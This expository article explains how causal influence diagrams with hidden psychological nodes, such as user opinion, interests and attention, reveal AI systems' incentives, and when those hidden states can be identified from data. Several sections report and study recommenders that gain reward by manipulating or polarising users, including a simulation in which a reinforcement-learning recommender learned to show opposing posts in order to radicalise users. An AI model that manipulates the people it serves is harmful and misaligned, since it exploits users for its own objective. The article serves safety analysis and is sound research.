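# Hidden psychological states in causal influence diagrams: what they reveal about an AI system's incentives, and whether they can be identified

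## Causal influence diagrams, hidden states and identifiability

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph of a decision problem that shows what information a decision-maker has, what its choice can affect, and which outcomes count as success. Decision analysts developed influence diagrams in the twentieth century to help people choose better. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) instead used the diagrams to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained to optimise an objective. More recently, *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduced CIDs to mathematicians, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) used them to state its central problem.

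Some researchers add nodes to causal influence diagrams for the psychological states of people who interact with an AI system, such as a user's opinion, mood or habit. Nobody observes these states directly, so an analysis of incentives that relies on them also raises the statistical question of whether any amount of data could determine their values.

### Nodes, arrows and numbers

A CID has three kinds of node. A decision node represents a choice the system makes, a utility node represents a quantity that counts towards the system's score, and a structure node (called a chance node in some papers) represents any other variable. Arrows represent causal influence and never form a loop. An arrow into a decision node is called an information link because the value at its tail is available to the system when it decides.

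Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a system that recommends a calorie intake to optimise a user's fitness. The best intake depends on how physically active the user is, which the system cannot measure, so it uses the step count from a fitness tracker. In the diagram, arrows run from physical activity to step count and to fitness, from step count to the recommendation, and from the recommendation to fitness. The diagram marks physical activity as hidden from the system by giving it no information link to the recommendation.

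The missing arrow means only that the system does not observe the variable when it makes its decision. A researcher might still measure the user's activity in a laboratory, but usually could not measure a mood or a belief directly. From here on, a latent state is a variable in the model that nobody ever observes directly.

A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") adds the quantities that the graph lacks. It gives every node except the decision a function that computes the node's value from its parents and a random input, which represents whatever the model leaves out. Each random input has a probability distribution. The decision node has no function until someone chooses a policy, which is a rule for making a choice based on the available information. The policy completes the model, so one can then compute the expected utility. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

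*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects test results both directly and through attendance. The following invented numbers make this a SCIM. Attendance is 90% if the lecture stays offline and 50% if it goes online. The average test score is 40 points, plus 40 times the share of students attending, plus 10 if the lecture is online. The average is therefore 76 points offline and 70 online, so the optimal policy is to keep the lecture offline.

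### The instrumental control incentive

Does the lecturer have an incentive to control attendance? Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, explain the idea with two copies of the decision. One copy acts on the world only through the variable in question, here attendance, and the other copy acts in every other way. If changing the first copy alone would change the expected utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on the variable. In symbols, the incentive on a variable $X$ exists, given the information $pa$ that the system has when it decides, if for every optimal policy $\pi^*$

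$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa].$$

Here $U$ is total utility, $d$ is some alternative decision, and $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would have taken under $d$. $U_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if $X$ took that value while the actual decision kept all its other effects. In the lecture example, if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were the 50% that an online lecture would have produced, the score would be 60 instead of 76, so the incentive exists.

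The inequality establishes that the path through attendance matters to the score. Whether an optimal policy raises or lowers attendance depends on everything else the decision does. If the bonus for an online lecture rises from 10 points to 20, online wins by 80 to 76 even though it empties the room. The incentive on attendance remains, since restoring attendance to 90% would raise the score to 96.

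Checking the inequality requires all the numbers, but Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021 that the graph alone gives part of the answer. A graph with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. Attendance lies on such a path. Student illness does not, because it affects attendance but is not affected by the lecturer's decision. The lecturer would gain from abolishing illness (decision analysts say that illness has positive value of control) but has no means of doing so, and the incentive requires both. A side-effect, which is a variable that the decision changes without any consequence for utility, also fails the test.

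A graph admits an incentive if at least one SCIM with that graph has it. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, proves the "if" half of the theorem by building such a SCIM. Every node on the path copies the value of the node before it, and everything else is set to zero. The decision is 0 or 1, and the utility is the copy that arrives at the end of the path, so the best choice is 1. Replacing the value at $X$ with what it would have been under 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0. So any graph with the path has at least one SCIM with the incentive, though other SCIMs with the same graph may not have it. For example, if attendance made no difference to test scores, the lecture diagram could look the same, but the incentive would be gone.

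A missing path is thus stronger evidence than a path that is present. If the graph is right and has no path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If it has a path, the incentive is possible, but its strength can't be determined without numbers. Everitt and colleagues list this among the limits of their method, along with the need to know already which variables cause which. They add that the second limit is less serious than it looks, because many causal relations follow from how designers build a system and its objective. That is fair for the parts that designers build, but it helps little with an arrow from a message to a reader's mood.

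Whether a system meets the path criterion also depends on how the analyst draws it. Carey describes a learning system that satisfies the criterion for a future state of its environment if the analyst treats the whole learner as the agent. The same physical machine fails the criterion if the agent is taken to be only the component that picks the action with the highest estimated value. Psychological nodes raise a simpler version of this problem. An analyst can take any diagram with an arrow from decision to utility and insert a node called "trust" in the middle of the arrow. The new diagram admits an incentive on trust, and it would admit one on boredom if the node had that label instead. The theorem assumes the node, so it cannot be evidence that the node corresponds to anything in the user.

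This analysis has two further limits. The incentive is a property of optimal policies, and a trained system may not be optimal. The theorem also covers only one decision, so applying it to a system that acts repeatedly means either treating the whole policy as a single choice or holding all the other decisions fixed. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that both options have drawbacks.

### How large is the incentive?

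The quantity inside the definition has a longer history in statistics. Carey and colleagues point out that their condition amounts to a nonzero natural indirect effect of the decision on utility through $X$. The natural indirect effect is the part of an action's effect on an outcome that passes through a given intermediate variable, or mediator. For an action that moves from a baseline $x^*$ to $x$, a mediator $Z$ and an outcome $Y$, it is

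$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*,\,Z_x}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

One leaves the action at its baseline, lets the mediator take the value it would have had under the other action, and records the change in the outcome. In the lecture example, with offline as the baseline, the effect through attendance is minus 16 points and the direct effect of going online is plus 10, which together give the total change of minus 6. They add up so neatly only because the invented scoring rule is linear. (Indirect effects along chosen paths generalise to path-specific effects, on which some proposals for safer objectives depend.)

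So the size of an incentive is a causal quantity that one would have to estimate, and doing so is difficult. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates why with a drug that gives some patients a headache, for which they take aspirin. The aspirin may affect the disease directly, or strengthen or weaken the drug. To find the indirect effect through aspirin, one must withhold the drug from each patient and give the patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken on the drug. Nobody can observe that amount in an untreated patient, and treating the patient to learn it means the patient is no longer untreated. Randomisation does not remove the difficulty, because it puts different people in the two groups.

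Statisticians address this problem by making assumptions, and *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models* (2019) uses a standard set of sufficient conditions. A typical condition is that no unmeasured factor affects both the mediator and the outcome. Diligence would violate this condition in a real lecture course, since diligent students both attend and score well. Carey encounters the same problem with a content recommender whose objective is the number of clicks users would have given if their opinions had not changed. No experiment can determine that number without further assumptions. These difficulties arise even with observable mediators, such as aspirin tablets, and a hidden mediator adds a second problem.

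### Mediators and effect modifiers

The aspirin example also shows the difference between a mediator and an effect modifier, which is easy to miss when the variable is a state of mind. If patients take aspirin because the drug gave them a headache, aspirin use is a mediator, because the drug changes it and it changes the outcome. Suppose instead that some patients take a daily aspirin for their heart, and would do so with or without the drug. If the drug works better in those patients, their aspirin use is an effect modifier, because the size of the drug's effect depends on it but the drug does not change it.

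A mediator between decision and utility lies on the path that the criterion for an instrumental control incentive requires, but a pure modifier does not, because no arrow reaches it from the decision. A system may gain a good deal from information about a modifier, for instance in choosing whom to target, and still have no instrumental control incentive on it. A user's mood before opening an app can only be a modifier of what the app then does, while the mood an hour later may be a mediator. A diagram with a single node called "mood" does not distinguish the two.

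A variable can also play both roles. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated, and for whom the drug works only when aspirin is present. Measured from the untreated state, the drug has no direct effect on this patient. It also has no indirect effect if aspirin alone cures nothing, yet treatment cures the patient. In the treated state, removing the aspirin undoes the cure. The definition of the instrumental control incentive starts from the optimal decision, which here is to treat, so it captures the aspirin's role. An estimate of the indirect effect from the untreated state would miss it.

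### What data can and cannot fix

Latent states are not observed, so evidence about them comes from proxies, which are observed variables such as a survey answer, a click or a tracker's step count. A measurement model is an assumed relation between a latent state and its proxies, including error rates. For example, a step count is a poor measure of activity for someone who cycles, so anyone who infers activity from steps has assumed, even if only implicitly, how often such errors occur.

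A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the stated kind, together with the stated assumptions, would fix it uniquely. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, give the formal version for models with a latent variable: two different settings of the model's parameters never produce the same distribution of observed data. A survey shows how this can hold or fail. Suppose that 30% of users answer yes to "Are you feeling low?", and that the latent state is whether a user really is in a low mood. Write $p$ for the share of users who are, $a$ for the chance that such a user says yes, and $b$ for the chance that anyone else does. Then

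$$0.30 = a\,p + b\,(1-p).$$

If earlier work has established that $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.1, the equation has one solution, so the share of users in a low mood is identified, at about 29%.

If the earlier work supports only ranges, with $a$ between 0.6 and 0.9 and $b$ between 0.05 and 0.2, then $p$ could be anything from about 14% to about 45%. It is partially identified, meaning that data and assumptions confine it to a range. More respondents would shrink the margin of error on the 30%, from roughly nine percentage points with 100 respondents to about one with 10,000. But the gap between 14% and 45% would remain even if every user answered, because it comes from not knowing the error rates exactly. Only a better measurement model or a different kind of data can narrow it.

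Identification up to relabelling lies between these two cases. Suppose the error rates are unknown, but users answer three yes-or-no questions whose answers are correlated only because of mood. The answers are then enough to recover two hidden groups, their sizes, and how each group tends to answer. They are not enough to tell which group is in a low mood, because swapping the labels leaves the predicted answers unchanged. Zheng and colleagues call this generic identifiability up to label swapping, where "generic" allows for rare degenerate cases, such as a question whose answers are unrelated to the hidden state. They consider it sufficient for most applications, since strict uniqueness generally fails in latent models. The remaining ambiguity matters more for a psychological node, because the node is drawn to represent a particular state. Identifying which group is in that state requires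 an outside assumption, for example that people in a low mood say yes more often than others do.

Simulating agents is one way around the identifiability problem, because the simulator records their true mental states. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) puts preferences and beliefs into a structural causal model as hidden causes of where simulated agents go, and trains a network to infer them from the agents' paths. The recorded states can be used both to train the network and to check its inferences. The paper does not claim that the states would be identifiable without this supervision. Human users' true mental states are not recorded this way, so inferences about them have to be validated against weaker evidence.

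A causal influence diagram can show an incentive involving a psychological state even when no data could reveal that state's value. A state that researchers can measure well may also lie on no path to utility. For each proposed node, researchers therefore need to ask what it adds to what the diagram shows about the system's incentives. They also need to ask which proxies they would need to learn the node's value, what they would have to assume about the proxies' errors, and how they could independently check both the proxies and the assumptions.

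## User opinion in a content-recommendation diagram

Everitt and colleagues drew a causal influence diagram of a system that chooses which posts to show a social media user. Its designers want posts that match the user's interests and attract clicks, but they do not want the system to polarise users to make their clicks easier to predict, a danger that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had raised. The diagram therefore includes the user's opinions before and after seeing the posts.

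### Five nodes

The user's original opinions are the ones held before the system shows any posts. An arrow runs from them to the system's model of those opinions, and an information link runs from the model to the decision, which is the choice of posts. The posts affect the user's influenced opinions, which also depend on the original ones. The utility node is clicks, which depend on the posts, because a user can click only on what the system shows, and on the influenced opinions, because people click on what interests them.

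One directed path therefore leads straight from posts to clicks and another passes through influenced opinions, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommender may get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict. The diagram admits no such incentive on the original opinions or on the system's model of them, because no arrow leads from the posts to either.

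If an analyst leaves out the influenced opinions, the arrow from posts to clicks represents every way posts produce clicks, including by changing the user's mind. The smaller diagram is still correct, and with the right numbers it gives the same optimal posts. But it has no node for the influenced opinions, so an analyst cannot use it to ask whether the system gains by changing them. Adding the node separates the effect through opinions from the direct effect, which matters when designers want to block one and keep the other.

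The analyst could instead keep the node and leave out the arrow from posts to influenced opinions. Leaving it out makes the strong empirical claim that posts have no effect on opinion. The evidence favours drawing the arrow. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which changes to recommender algorithms affected users' moods, beliefs and preferences. The incentive also requires that such changes lead to more clicks, which is a separate question.

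### Two models with the same clicks

Data on posts and clicks are not enough to answer that question. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a system opens each session with either neutral or provocative posts, and the user afterwards either holds a certain opinion (opinion 1) or does not.

In Model A, posts change opinion. The user holds opinion 1 with probability 0.2 after neutral posts and 0.8 after provocative ones. The click rate for the session is 0.7 among users with opinion 1 and 0.2 among the rest, whichever posts they saw. The average click rates are

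$$0.2\times 0.7+0.8\times 0.2=0.30 \;\text{ (neutral)}, \qquad 0.8\times 0.7+0.2\times 0.2=0.60 \;\text{ (provocative)}.$$

In Model B, posts never change users' opinions, and 20% of users hold opinion 1. Users of either opinion click on provocative posts at a rate of 0.60 and on other posts at a rate of 0.30.

The optimal policy in both models is to show provocative posts. We can test for an instrumental control incentive on opinion by keeping the provocative posts but giving opinion the value it would have had after neutral ones. This lowers the click rate from 0.60 to 0.30 in Model A but leaves it at 0.60 in Model B, so the incentive is present only in Model A.

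If a platform assigned the posts at random to millions of users, it would find click rates of 0.30 and 0.60 either way. Randomisation rules out the possibility that provocative posts mostly reached people who click a lot anyway, so the experiment identifies the total effect of posts on clicks, but not how much of that effect passes through opinion. Models in which posts affect clicks both directly and through opinion fit the data just as well. For example, provocative posts might raise the chance of opinion 1 to 0.5 and also add 0.15 to everyone's click rate directly.

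| | Model A | Mixed model | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click rate after neutral posts | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Click rate after provocative posts | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Chance of opinion 1 after provocative posts | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Click rate with provocative posts, if opinion stayed as after neutral posts | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Instrumental control incentive on opinion | yes | yes | no |

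All three models are compatible with the diagram of Everitt and colleagues, because an arrow allows for an effect of zero. Carey and colleagues cite an argument by Miller and others that nobody can infer incentives without causal assumptions. Here the assumption would have to be about what happens in the user's mind. Surveys of users' opinions could narrow the possibilities, depending on how accurately people report what they think.

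### Rewarding predicted clicks

Carey and colleagues observe that designers can do little about how posts affect opinion, but they can change the system's objective. Their redesign rewards the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. Posts still affect influenced opinions, but no arrow runs from influenced opinions to the utility, so any change in the user becomes a side-effect. The diagram still admits an incentive on predicted clicks, which gives the system a reason to choose posts the user would like.

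How much this changes the system's behaviour depends on which model is true. Suppose that 20% of users held opinion 1 before the session, so that neutral posts leave opinion as it was. The redesigned reward for provocative posts is the click rate in the fourth row of the table. In Model A this is 0.30, the same as for neutral posts, so the system no longer has a reason to show provocative posts. In Model B it is 0.60, and the system shows provocative posts as before. In the mixed model it is 0.45, which is still higher than 0.30, so the system keeps showing provocative posts and the share of users with opinion 1 still rises from 20% to 50%, even though there is no longer any incentive on opinion. Carey and colleagues warn of a similar problem, that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Here, how much a post appeals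 to the original user may be a proxy for how much it would change that user.

The designers also have to find the number in that row, which is the counterfactual quantity that the experiment on posts and clicks could not identify. Under Model A, a click model fitted to ordinary records will predict 0.60 for provocative posts, because the records come from users whose opinions the posts had already changed. Everitt and colleagues recognise this and require the model to predict what the original user would click on. They suggest training it on posts offered individually. That works if opinion takes several posts to shift, since clicks on a single post then come from users whose opinions have not yet changed, but it fails if one headline can change a reader's mood before the click.

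*Discovering Agents* (2022) shows that the diagram does not reveal whether designers have met this requirement. The paper gives each variable a second node for its mechanism, the rule by which the variable responds to its causes. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first changes the second. If people's opinions responded differently to posts, a click model trained on past user data would be different, and so would the policy of a recommender trained to maximise predicted clicks. The policy therefore adapts to how posts influence users, even though the original diagram has no path from influenced opinions to utility. The paper interprets this as the recommender influencing the user in a goal-directed way.

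*Discovering Agents* concludes that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only when no mechanism other than the decision's depends on another mechanism. This criticism applies more to the diagram than to the proposal, because Everitt and colleagues state the requirement in their text, and *Discovering Agents* acknowledges that they probably had a different training procedure in mind. But anyone who checks only the diagram could approve a system that still benefits from changing users' opinions.

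### Which arrows follow from the design

The defence that causal structure often follows from design choices holds for some arrows in the recommendation diagram. Designers decide that the system will use a model of the user's opinions to choose posts, and that clicks will count as success. They also build the interface that makes clicks depend on posts. They choose the data for the model of opinions, but whether those data contain any information about opinions depends on the users.

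The arrows from posts to influenced opinions and from influenced opinions to clicks create the incentive. Both are claims about human psychology, so the defence does not cover the human node. The defence works better for the redesign, because designers who control how the click model is trained can ensure that influenced opinions have no effect on the reward.

*Discovering Agents* gives a user's preferences as a good example of a variable to include. It also requires that an analyst know how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it, since otherwise its causal relations to other variables are ill-defined. Clicks and posts meet that requirement easily. Opinion meets it less easily, because surveys measure it imperfectly and most ways of intervening on it consist of showing people something, which may also affect their clicks in ways that don't depend on their opinion.

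The graph alone cannot show how strong an incentive is. In the table, the effect through opinion is 0.30 in Model A and 0.15 in the mixed model, but both models have the same graph. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that relationships that change over time are difficult to express in causal diagrams. For example, it would be hard to represent a user who finds provocation exciting in the first week and tiresome by the tenth.

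### User tampering

A recommender usually makes many recommendations in a row, and early ones can affect how a user responds to later ones. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) analyses recommenders that learn from this sequence by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In the paper's simplest diagram, which does not include the user's mind, the system observes a record of the user's recent clicks, makes a recommendation and receives a reward that depends on how the record changes.

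Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that a diagram that represents the user only by click records leaves out something important, the user's interests. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable for the user's interests at each step. Earlier recommendations affect this variable, which in turn affects the next click record.

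The story of Alice and Bob supports only the arrow from interests to clicks. It would hold even if recommendations could never change either student's interests, which would then be only an effect modifier. The incentive also requires the arrow from recommendations to later interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans base that arrow on the intuition that what people read may change what interests them, and they describe the arrow as acknowledging a possibility. With both arrows, a path runs from a recommendation through the user's later interests and click record to a later reward.

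They call the resulting behaviour user tampering. Tampering is learnable if the system can influence the user's interests in a way that raises its expected reward. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, its trained policy makes a different recommendation from the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on interests. Nobody can train a recommender on real users in such a world, but researchers can simulate one.

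In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to each of five users, drawing on a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and earns one point per click. The strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing posts and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. When a left-wing or right-wing user sees a post from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on posts from their own side rises by a random factor, but never above 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research by Bail and colleagues, who found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

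The trained recommender treated left-wing users in three stages. Early on, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist posts, and the responses revealed the user's type. In roughly the second quarter of the session, it mostly showed right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked on. For the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It kept to the initial preferences of the centrist user, who could not be polarised in the simulation. The same stages appeared with users that were not in its training.

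A hypothetical example illustrates how showing right-wing posts first can increase total clicks. Suppose a strongly left-wing user has a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post, and each right-wing post they see multiplies that chance by 1.05. Over 30 recommendations, showing only left-wing posts would get 12 clicks. Showing ten right-wing posts first would get about one click from those posts and raise the chance to about 65%, so the 20 left-wing posts that follow would get about 13 more, for a total of about 14. Over 15 recommendations, the same strategy would get about 4 clicks instead of 6. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that optimising over a longer period gives a system more opportunities for manipulation.

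Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude comparison policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept to the source with the best click rate so far. It earned similar rewards. They find this more concerning, because the recommender learned to polarise users in repeated training runs even though a safer policy would have done about as well. However, the comparison shows only roughly how much tampering increased rewards, since random recommendations also include some opposing posts and so polarise users by accident.

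The simulation is good evidence that a standard learning algorithm can find and use an effect of posts on opinion, but not that the effect exists in real users, because the programmers built it into the simulation. They also chose a version of the algorithm that provably converges on the optimal policy, so the result is weaker evidence about the larger neural-network systems that platforms use. Kasirzadeh and Evans call the environment highly abstracted and recommend more realistic simulations.

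They are also doubtful about the predicted-clicks redesign. It requires a detailed model of what each user likes, and that model has to change when the user does. If someone becomes interested in politics for reasons unrelated to the recommender, a system that relies on their original opinions will keep showing them too little political content. To update the model safely, designers would have to distinguish changes that the recommender caused from changes that would have happened anyway, which they could not do from clicks alone in Models A and B.

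### Incentives and manipulation

An incentive to tamper with a user's opinions covers only one of the four aspects of manipulation that Carroll and colleagues describe. The other three are intent, covertness (how unaware people are that a system is trying to change them) and harm. In their account, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training, and they use instrumental control incentives as one way to make this precise.

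A system with an incentive to manipulate may never learn to do so, because its training data may be too limited or training may settle on a policy that is good enough without manipulation. A language model can also pick up manipulative behaviour without any incentive to manipulate, by imitating text from the internet. Carroll and colleagues still consider incentives crucial, because they expect training incentives to cause a significant portion of the manipulation that systems learn, and because designers can change those incentives.

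The absence of an incentive on opinion can also be misleading. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender that maximises the time a user spends watching. The user prefers either comedy or drama, and will watch anything that fits this preference or is addictive. The recommender cannot change the preference, so it has no incentive on it. Yet one of its two optimal policies is to show every user addictive content, and the other is to show users what they like. Similarly, provocative posts in Model B attract clicks without changing anyone's opinion. An analyst who checked only for an incentive on preference or opinion would find nothing wrong with either system.

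Ward and colleagues also propose a test of intent. A system intends an outcome if some alternative action would have served it just as well, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In Model A, if users were certain to end up with the opinions that provocative posts produce, neutral posts would also earn a click rate of 0.60, so the change in opinion was the reason for provoking them. In Model B, neutral posts would still earn 0.30. Researchers can run the test on a system's behaviour without knowing its goals, by fixing the outcome and observing whether the policy changes. Fixing a user's opinion is possible in a simulator but not with real people on a platform.

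It may also be unclear what the opinion node represents. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Carroll and colleagues point out that a person's preferences and beliefs are hard to separate, and that it is often unclear which nodes and arrows are right for a given system. A news recommender that updates a reader's beliefs may simply be keeping the reader informed, and a system that orders mathematics exercises is useful only if it changes what students believe. If one node covers both a reader's knowledge of events and the reader's hostility towards the other party, an incentive on that node could be to inform or to polarise.

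## Attention in ranked feeds

Attention is a human node that researchers have a good chance of identifying. Surveys measure opinion imperfectly, but a camera can record whether a user looked at an item, and search engineers have long estimated this from clicks. They need the estimate because people click mostly on results near the top of a page, so raw clicks exaggerate the value of items the system already ranks highly.

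### From ranking to reward

In a simple diagram of a ranked feed, the decision is the order in which the system lists items. Arrows run from the ranking to attention (which items the user looks at), from attention to clicks, and from clicks to the reward. Another arrow runs from relevance (how well an item suits the user) to clicks. Relevance is an effect modifier because the ranking does not change it.

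Attention lies on the path from ranking to reward, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on attention. Suppose users look at slot 1 on 90% of visits and at slot 2 on 30%, and that when they look at an article, they click on it half the time if it is good and a fifth of the time if it is mediocre. Listing the good article first gives 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.51 clicks per visit. If the order stayed the same but each article got the attention it would have had in the opposite order, there would be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.33 clicks per visit, so the incentive is present.

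Most readers would want that ranking, but the path criterion gives the same result for a feed that puts a lurid photograph first because few people can ignore it. The criterion flags attention in any system rewarded for clicks, as long as the ranking affects where people look and people click on what they see. It therefore cannot distinguish a feed that serves readers from one that captures their attention. To tell them apart, an analyst has to find out whether people looked, and then why.

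### Estimating attention from clicks

Most click models assume the examination hypothesis, which splits the chance of a click into two factors:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{look} \mid \text{position}) \times P(\text{click} \mid \text{look}, \text{item}).$$

The second factor serves as the measure of relevance. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis, 2026) explains that the hypothesis consists of two claims: nobody clicks on an item without looking at it, and once a person has looked, the item's position has no further effect on whether they click. The second claim means that the ranking affects clicks only through attention. A similar assumption about posts and opinion would have ruled out Model B and the mixed model in the previous section.

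Suppose item A always appears in slot 1, where 40% of users click on it, and item B always appears in slot 2, where 10% do. If users look at slot 2 half as often as slot 1, B would get 20% in slot 1, so A is more relevant. If they look at slot 2 only a fifth as often, B would get 50% in slot 1, so B is more relevant. The current order yields 50 clicks per 100 visits. Reversing it would lower the total to 40 in the first case and raise it to 58 in the second. The existing records are consistent with both cases, so they are not enough to determine which order would get more clicks.

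An experiment can separate the effect of position from the effect of relevance. If the system shows A in slot 2 to a random sample of users and 20% of them click, compared with 40% in slot 1, then users look at slot 2 half as often as at slot 1, and A is twice as relevant as B. The clicks determine only these ratios. They are consistent with everyone looking at slot 1 and 40% wanting A, or with half looking at slot 1 and 80% of those wanting A. Since at most 100% can want A, the share who look at slot 1 is only partially identified, between 40% and 100%.

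The ratios are enough to rank items and to calculate the size of the incentive in clicks, because giving A the attention of slot 2 instead of slot 1 reduces clicks by 20 per 100 visits whichever scale is right. That conclusion depends on the examination hypothesis, which attributes the whole effect of position on clicks to whether users look at the item.

*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) uses a small pilot experiment of this kind, which moves items from lower ranks to the top at random. It then weights each click by the inverse of the chance that a user looked at that position, so a click in slot 2 would count double in the example. This method substantially improved the results of a working search engine. But random swaps make the ranking worse while the experiment runs, and *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*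 (2018) also finds them statistically inefficient. It instead uses the swaps that occur anyway when a company has run more than one ranking function.

### When clicks are enough

*Identifiability Matters* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the general condition for identifying relevance under the examination hypothesis. It uses a graph with a point for each position and a line between two points if at least one item has appeared in both positions. Relevance is identifiable up to scale if and only if this graph is connected, meaning that a chain of lines links every point to every other.

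This is because an item that appears in two positions fixes the ratio of their looking probabilities, and multiplying these ratios along a chain gives the ratio between any two positions in it. If the graph is in two separate pieces, doubling all the looking probabilities in one piece and halving the relevance of its items doesn't change any predicted click. A and B were unconnected until the swap joined them. In general, $K-1$ well-chosen swaps are enough to connect a graph in $K$ separate pieces.

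Some swaps need fewer users than others. If an item gets click rates $c_1$ and $c_2$ in two positions, each estimated from $N$ showings, Chen and colleagues show that the variance of the comparison is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{c_1}+\frac{1}{c_2}-2\right).$$

A's rates are 0.4 and 0.2, so the bracket is 5.5. Moving B to slot 1 would also connect the graph. But B's rates are 0.2 and 0.1, which makes the bracket 13, so the experiment would need about 2.4 times as many showings for the same precision.

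When the condition fails, a model can predict clicks almost perfectly and still be wrong about relevance. Chen and colleagues simulated clicks on a graph with two separate pieces and fitted three standard methods. All three predicted click probabilities with a mean squared error below $10^{-8}$, but their relevance estimates correlated with the true values at only 0.58, 0.71 and 0.83. After a single swap joined the pieces, the correlations were between 0.98 and 1.00.

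The condition also becomes harder to meet as the model of attention becomes more detailed. In two standard benchmark datasets, the graph was connected when looking depended on position alone. When looking also depended on the context in which an item appeared, 20 types of context were enough to disconnect one graph, and 200 were enough to disconnect the other. In TianGong-ST, a large collection of real search records, Chen and colleagues counted 20,704 factors that might affect looking, and the graph had 2,900 disconnected pieces. An analyst can reconnect a graph without new data by assuming that two similar positions are looked at equally often, but any error in that assumption carries over to the relevance estimates.

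Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, study models in which one neural network scores the item and another scores the position. They show that the two scores are approximately identifiable even when no item appears in more than one position, as long as the item score varies smoothly with the item's features and items with similar features appear in different positions. They also find that the ranking policy that collected the clicks does not make the estimates worse when the model describes users correctly, but can amplify errors when it does not. A connected graph guarantees a unique estimate, but that estimate may be wrong if the examination hypothesis is false.

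### Checking the estimates against gaze

The hypothesis would be false if, for example, users looked at both slots equally often but, because they trusted the system's first choice, were half as likely to click an item they saw in slot 2 as one they saw in slot 1. Item A's click rate would still fall from 40% to 20% after the swap. But giving A the attention it would have had in slot 2 would change nothing, so there would be no incentive on attention in this comparison. No swap can distinguish the two explanations, so telling them apart takes other data, such as a record of where users looked.

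In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of students who used Google to answer ten questions, and got usable recordings from 29 of 34. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first substantially more. To test whether this was because the first result was more relevant, Joachims and colleagues had independent judges rate the results without knowing their rank, and concluded that relevance does not fully explain the clicks. Users also favoured highly ranked links over more relevant ones they had seen, which the researchers call trust bias, and their clicks depended on the quality of the surrounding results.

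The recordings also contain errors. The tracker recorded a look at the first result before only 90.6% of students' clicks on it, and for the sixth result the figure was 81.8%. Joachims and colleagues attribute the gaps to the limits of the equipment. If nobody clicks without looking, the gaps estimate how often the tracker misses a look, which is one of the error rates a measurement model needs. They do not show how often the tracker records a look that never happened, or how often a person's eyes rest on a result without the person taking it in.

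More recent work uses carousels, the rows of swipeable pictures on streaming services. *RecGaze* (de Leon-Martinez, 2025) provides recordings of gaze, clicks and cursor movements, along with people's stated reasons for choosing a film. In the free-browsing task, 87 people each chose one film from each of 30 screens. Each screen had ten rows, one per genre, and each row held 15 films, five of them visible at a time.

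Kang and colleagues tested the examination hypothesis on 2,375 of these screen views, counting a film as examined if the eyes rested on it for at least 60 milliseconds. The genres were in random order, so films in the first and sixth rows should be about equally attractive. If the hypothesis held, users would click on examined films equally often in both rows. In the second column, they clicked on examined films 3.9% of the time in the first row and 1.3% in the sixth. The third column showed a similar gap, 3.3% to 1.5%, but the other three visible columns showed no significant difference. Kang and colleagues reject the hypothesis for this dataset and compare the pattern to trust bias.

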